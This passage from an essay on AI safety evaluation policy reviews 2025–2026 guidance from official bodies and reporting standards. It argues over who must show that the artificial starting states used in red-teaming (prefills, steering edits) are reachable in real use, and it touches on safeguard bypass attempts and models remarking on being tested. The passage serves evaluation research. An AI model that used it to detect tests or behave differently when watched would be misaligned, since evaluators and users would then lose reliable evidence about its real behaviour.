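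Among official bodies, the most relevant guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, asks evaluators to:

- specify what they are evaluating, and why, before they start
- keep the test as close to real use as is practical
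- justify whether the model's safeguards are on or off, and describe any attempts to bypass them
- tune prompts and settings on different data from the final test, and record the settings they discard
- report any remarks by the model about being tested, and discuss how this might affect the results.

The advice on tuning applies equally to choosing a prefill or a steering strength. But the Network wrote the document mainly for capability tests. The document excludes red-teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, and it leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other guidance. Evaluators are most likely to use artificial starting states in these areas.

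In a footnote to the same document, the Network says that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results from test conditions carry over to real ones. An evaluator who relies on an artificial starting state would presumably have to justify it under that rule, although the footnote doesn't mention starting states.

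*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a draft in January 2026 that covers only automated benchmarks. Voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation are to follow. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance. Presenting a conditional harm rate as a deployment rate is a mistake of this kind. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for designing assessments of almost any AI system. The method is too general to settle how a red team should choose its starting states.

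Under *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, evaluators document whether a test measures what they intend and what its known limitations are. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for the reports that accompany new models, allows a general statement about a group of evaluations to satisfy some criteria for each test in the group. This saves repetition but would be too lenient for starting states, because two prefills in the same group can give very different harm rates.

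*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws on 52 earlier papers to list what evaluators should report. The list includes the evaluation's goals, the evidence of its validity and the model's awareness of being tested, but has no separate heading for the starting state.

No official standard from 2025 or 2026 seems to include an explicit request for evaluators to justify the starting state. Adding one to a form might not change much by itself. Reuel and colleagues checked about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the results, such as a sampling setting. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

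### Who should have to prove what

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model behaves harmfully when started from an artificial state, and nobody knows whether real use could lead to an equivalent state. The developer still has to decide what to do. One view is that the result should count against the model only if the evaluator shows that the state is reachable. Another is that it should count unless the developer shows that the state is unreachable.

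The first view fits the warning from Mishra and colleagues against treating steering results as evidence about prompts. A large enough edit can make almost any model fail, so counting such failures by default would count against almost every model and wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Developers also couldn't prove that no prompt causes the same failure. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so no search could rule them all out. A developer could build a defence that stops every known text attack and still get no credit for it.

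But the number of possible strings is also a reason to put the burden on the developer. If nobody can search them all, an evaluator's failure to find a harmful prompt is weak evidence that none exists, yet the first rule would treat the model as safe. Che and colleagues add that developers often miss overtly harmful behaviour before release. Rare states also matter when a model has many users, and the bound in the invented evaluation still allows about 100 harmful conversations a day.

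The developer also holds most of the evidence. Lim and Neo note that monitoring real use depends on private traffic that independent evaluators can't see. Under the first rule, an outside evaluator would have to supply a reach probability that only the developer can measure.

This last argument seems the most persuasive, but it only supports asking the developer to show that a state is rare enough, rather than prove it unreachable. If the company in the invented evaluation searched all ten million conversations from one day and found no case, the bound on harm through this state would fall from about 100 conversations a day to about one. The search would provide little evidence about attackers, who choose their inputs, or about a new model that people will use differently. For many open-weight models, nobody has the logs to search.

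The choice of rule should depend on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that real use can reach the state, L the loss from going ahead if it can, and C the cost of holding back. Holding back is better when:

p > C / L

If the harm from going ahead would be 1,000 times the harm from waiting, a 0.1% chance of it is enough to justify waiting. Few artificial states come with evidence strong enough to put the chance below 0.1%, so the developer should have to provide that evidence. If the harm from going ahead would be only twice the harm from waiting, the chance has to exceed 50% to justify waiting, and the evaluator should have to show that the state is reachable.

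The developer should therefore carry the burden of proof before giving an agent control of a power grid, or of anything else where one rare failure could do lasting damage. The developer should also carry it before publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. Anyone who downloads the weights can make the edit, so the developer would have to show that the resulting harm is tolerable.

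An evaluator who tells the public that users of a chat service can make it produce malware should have to show a prompt that does so. The evaluator should also bear the burden of proof when a company is choosing between defences for a chat-only model, or deciding whether to delay a release over a minor fault that it could fix later. A harmful steered state is enough evidence for deciding what to investigate next.
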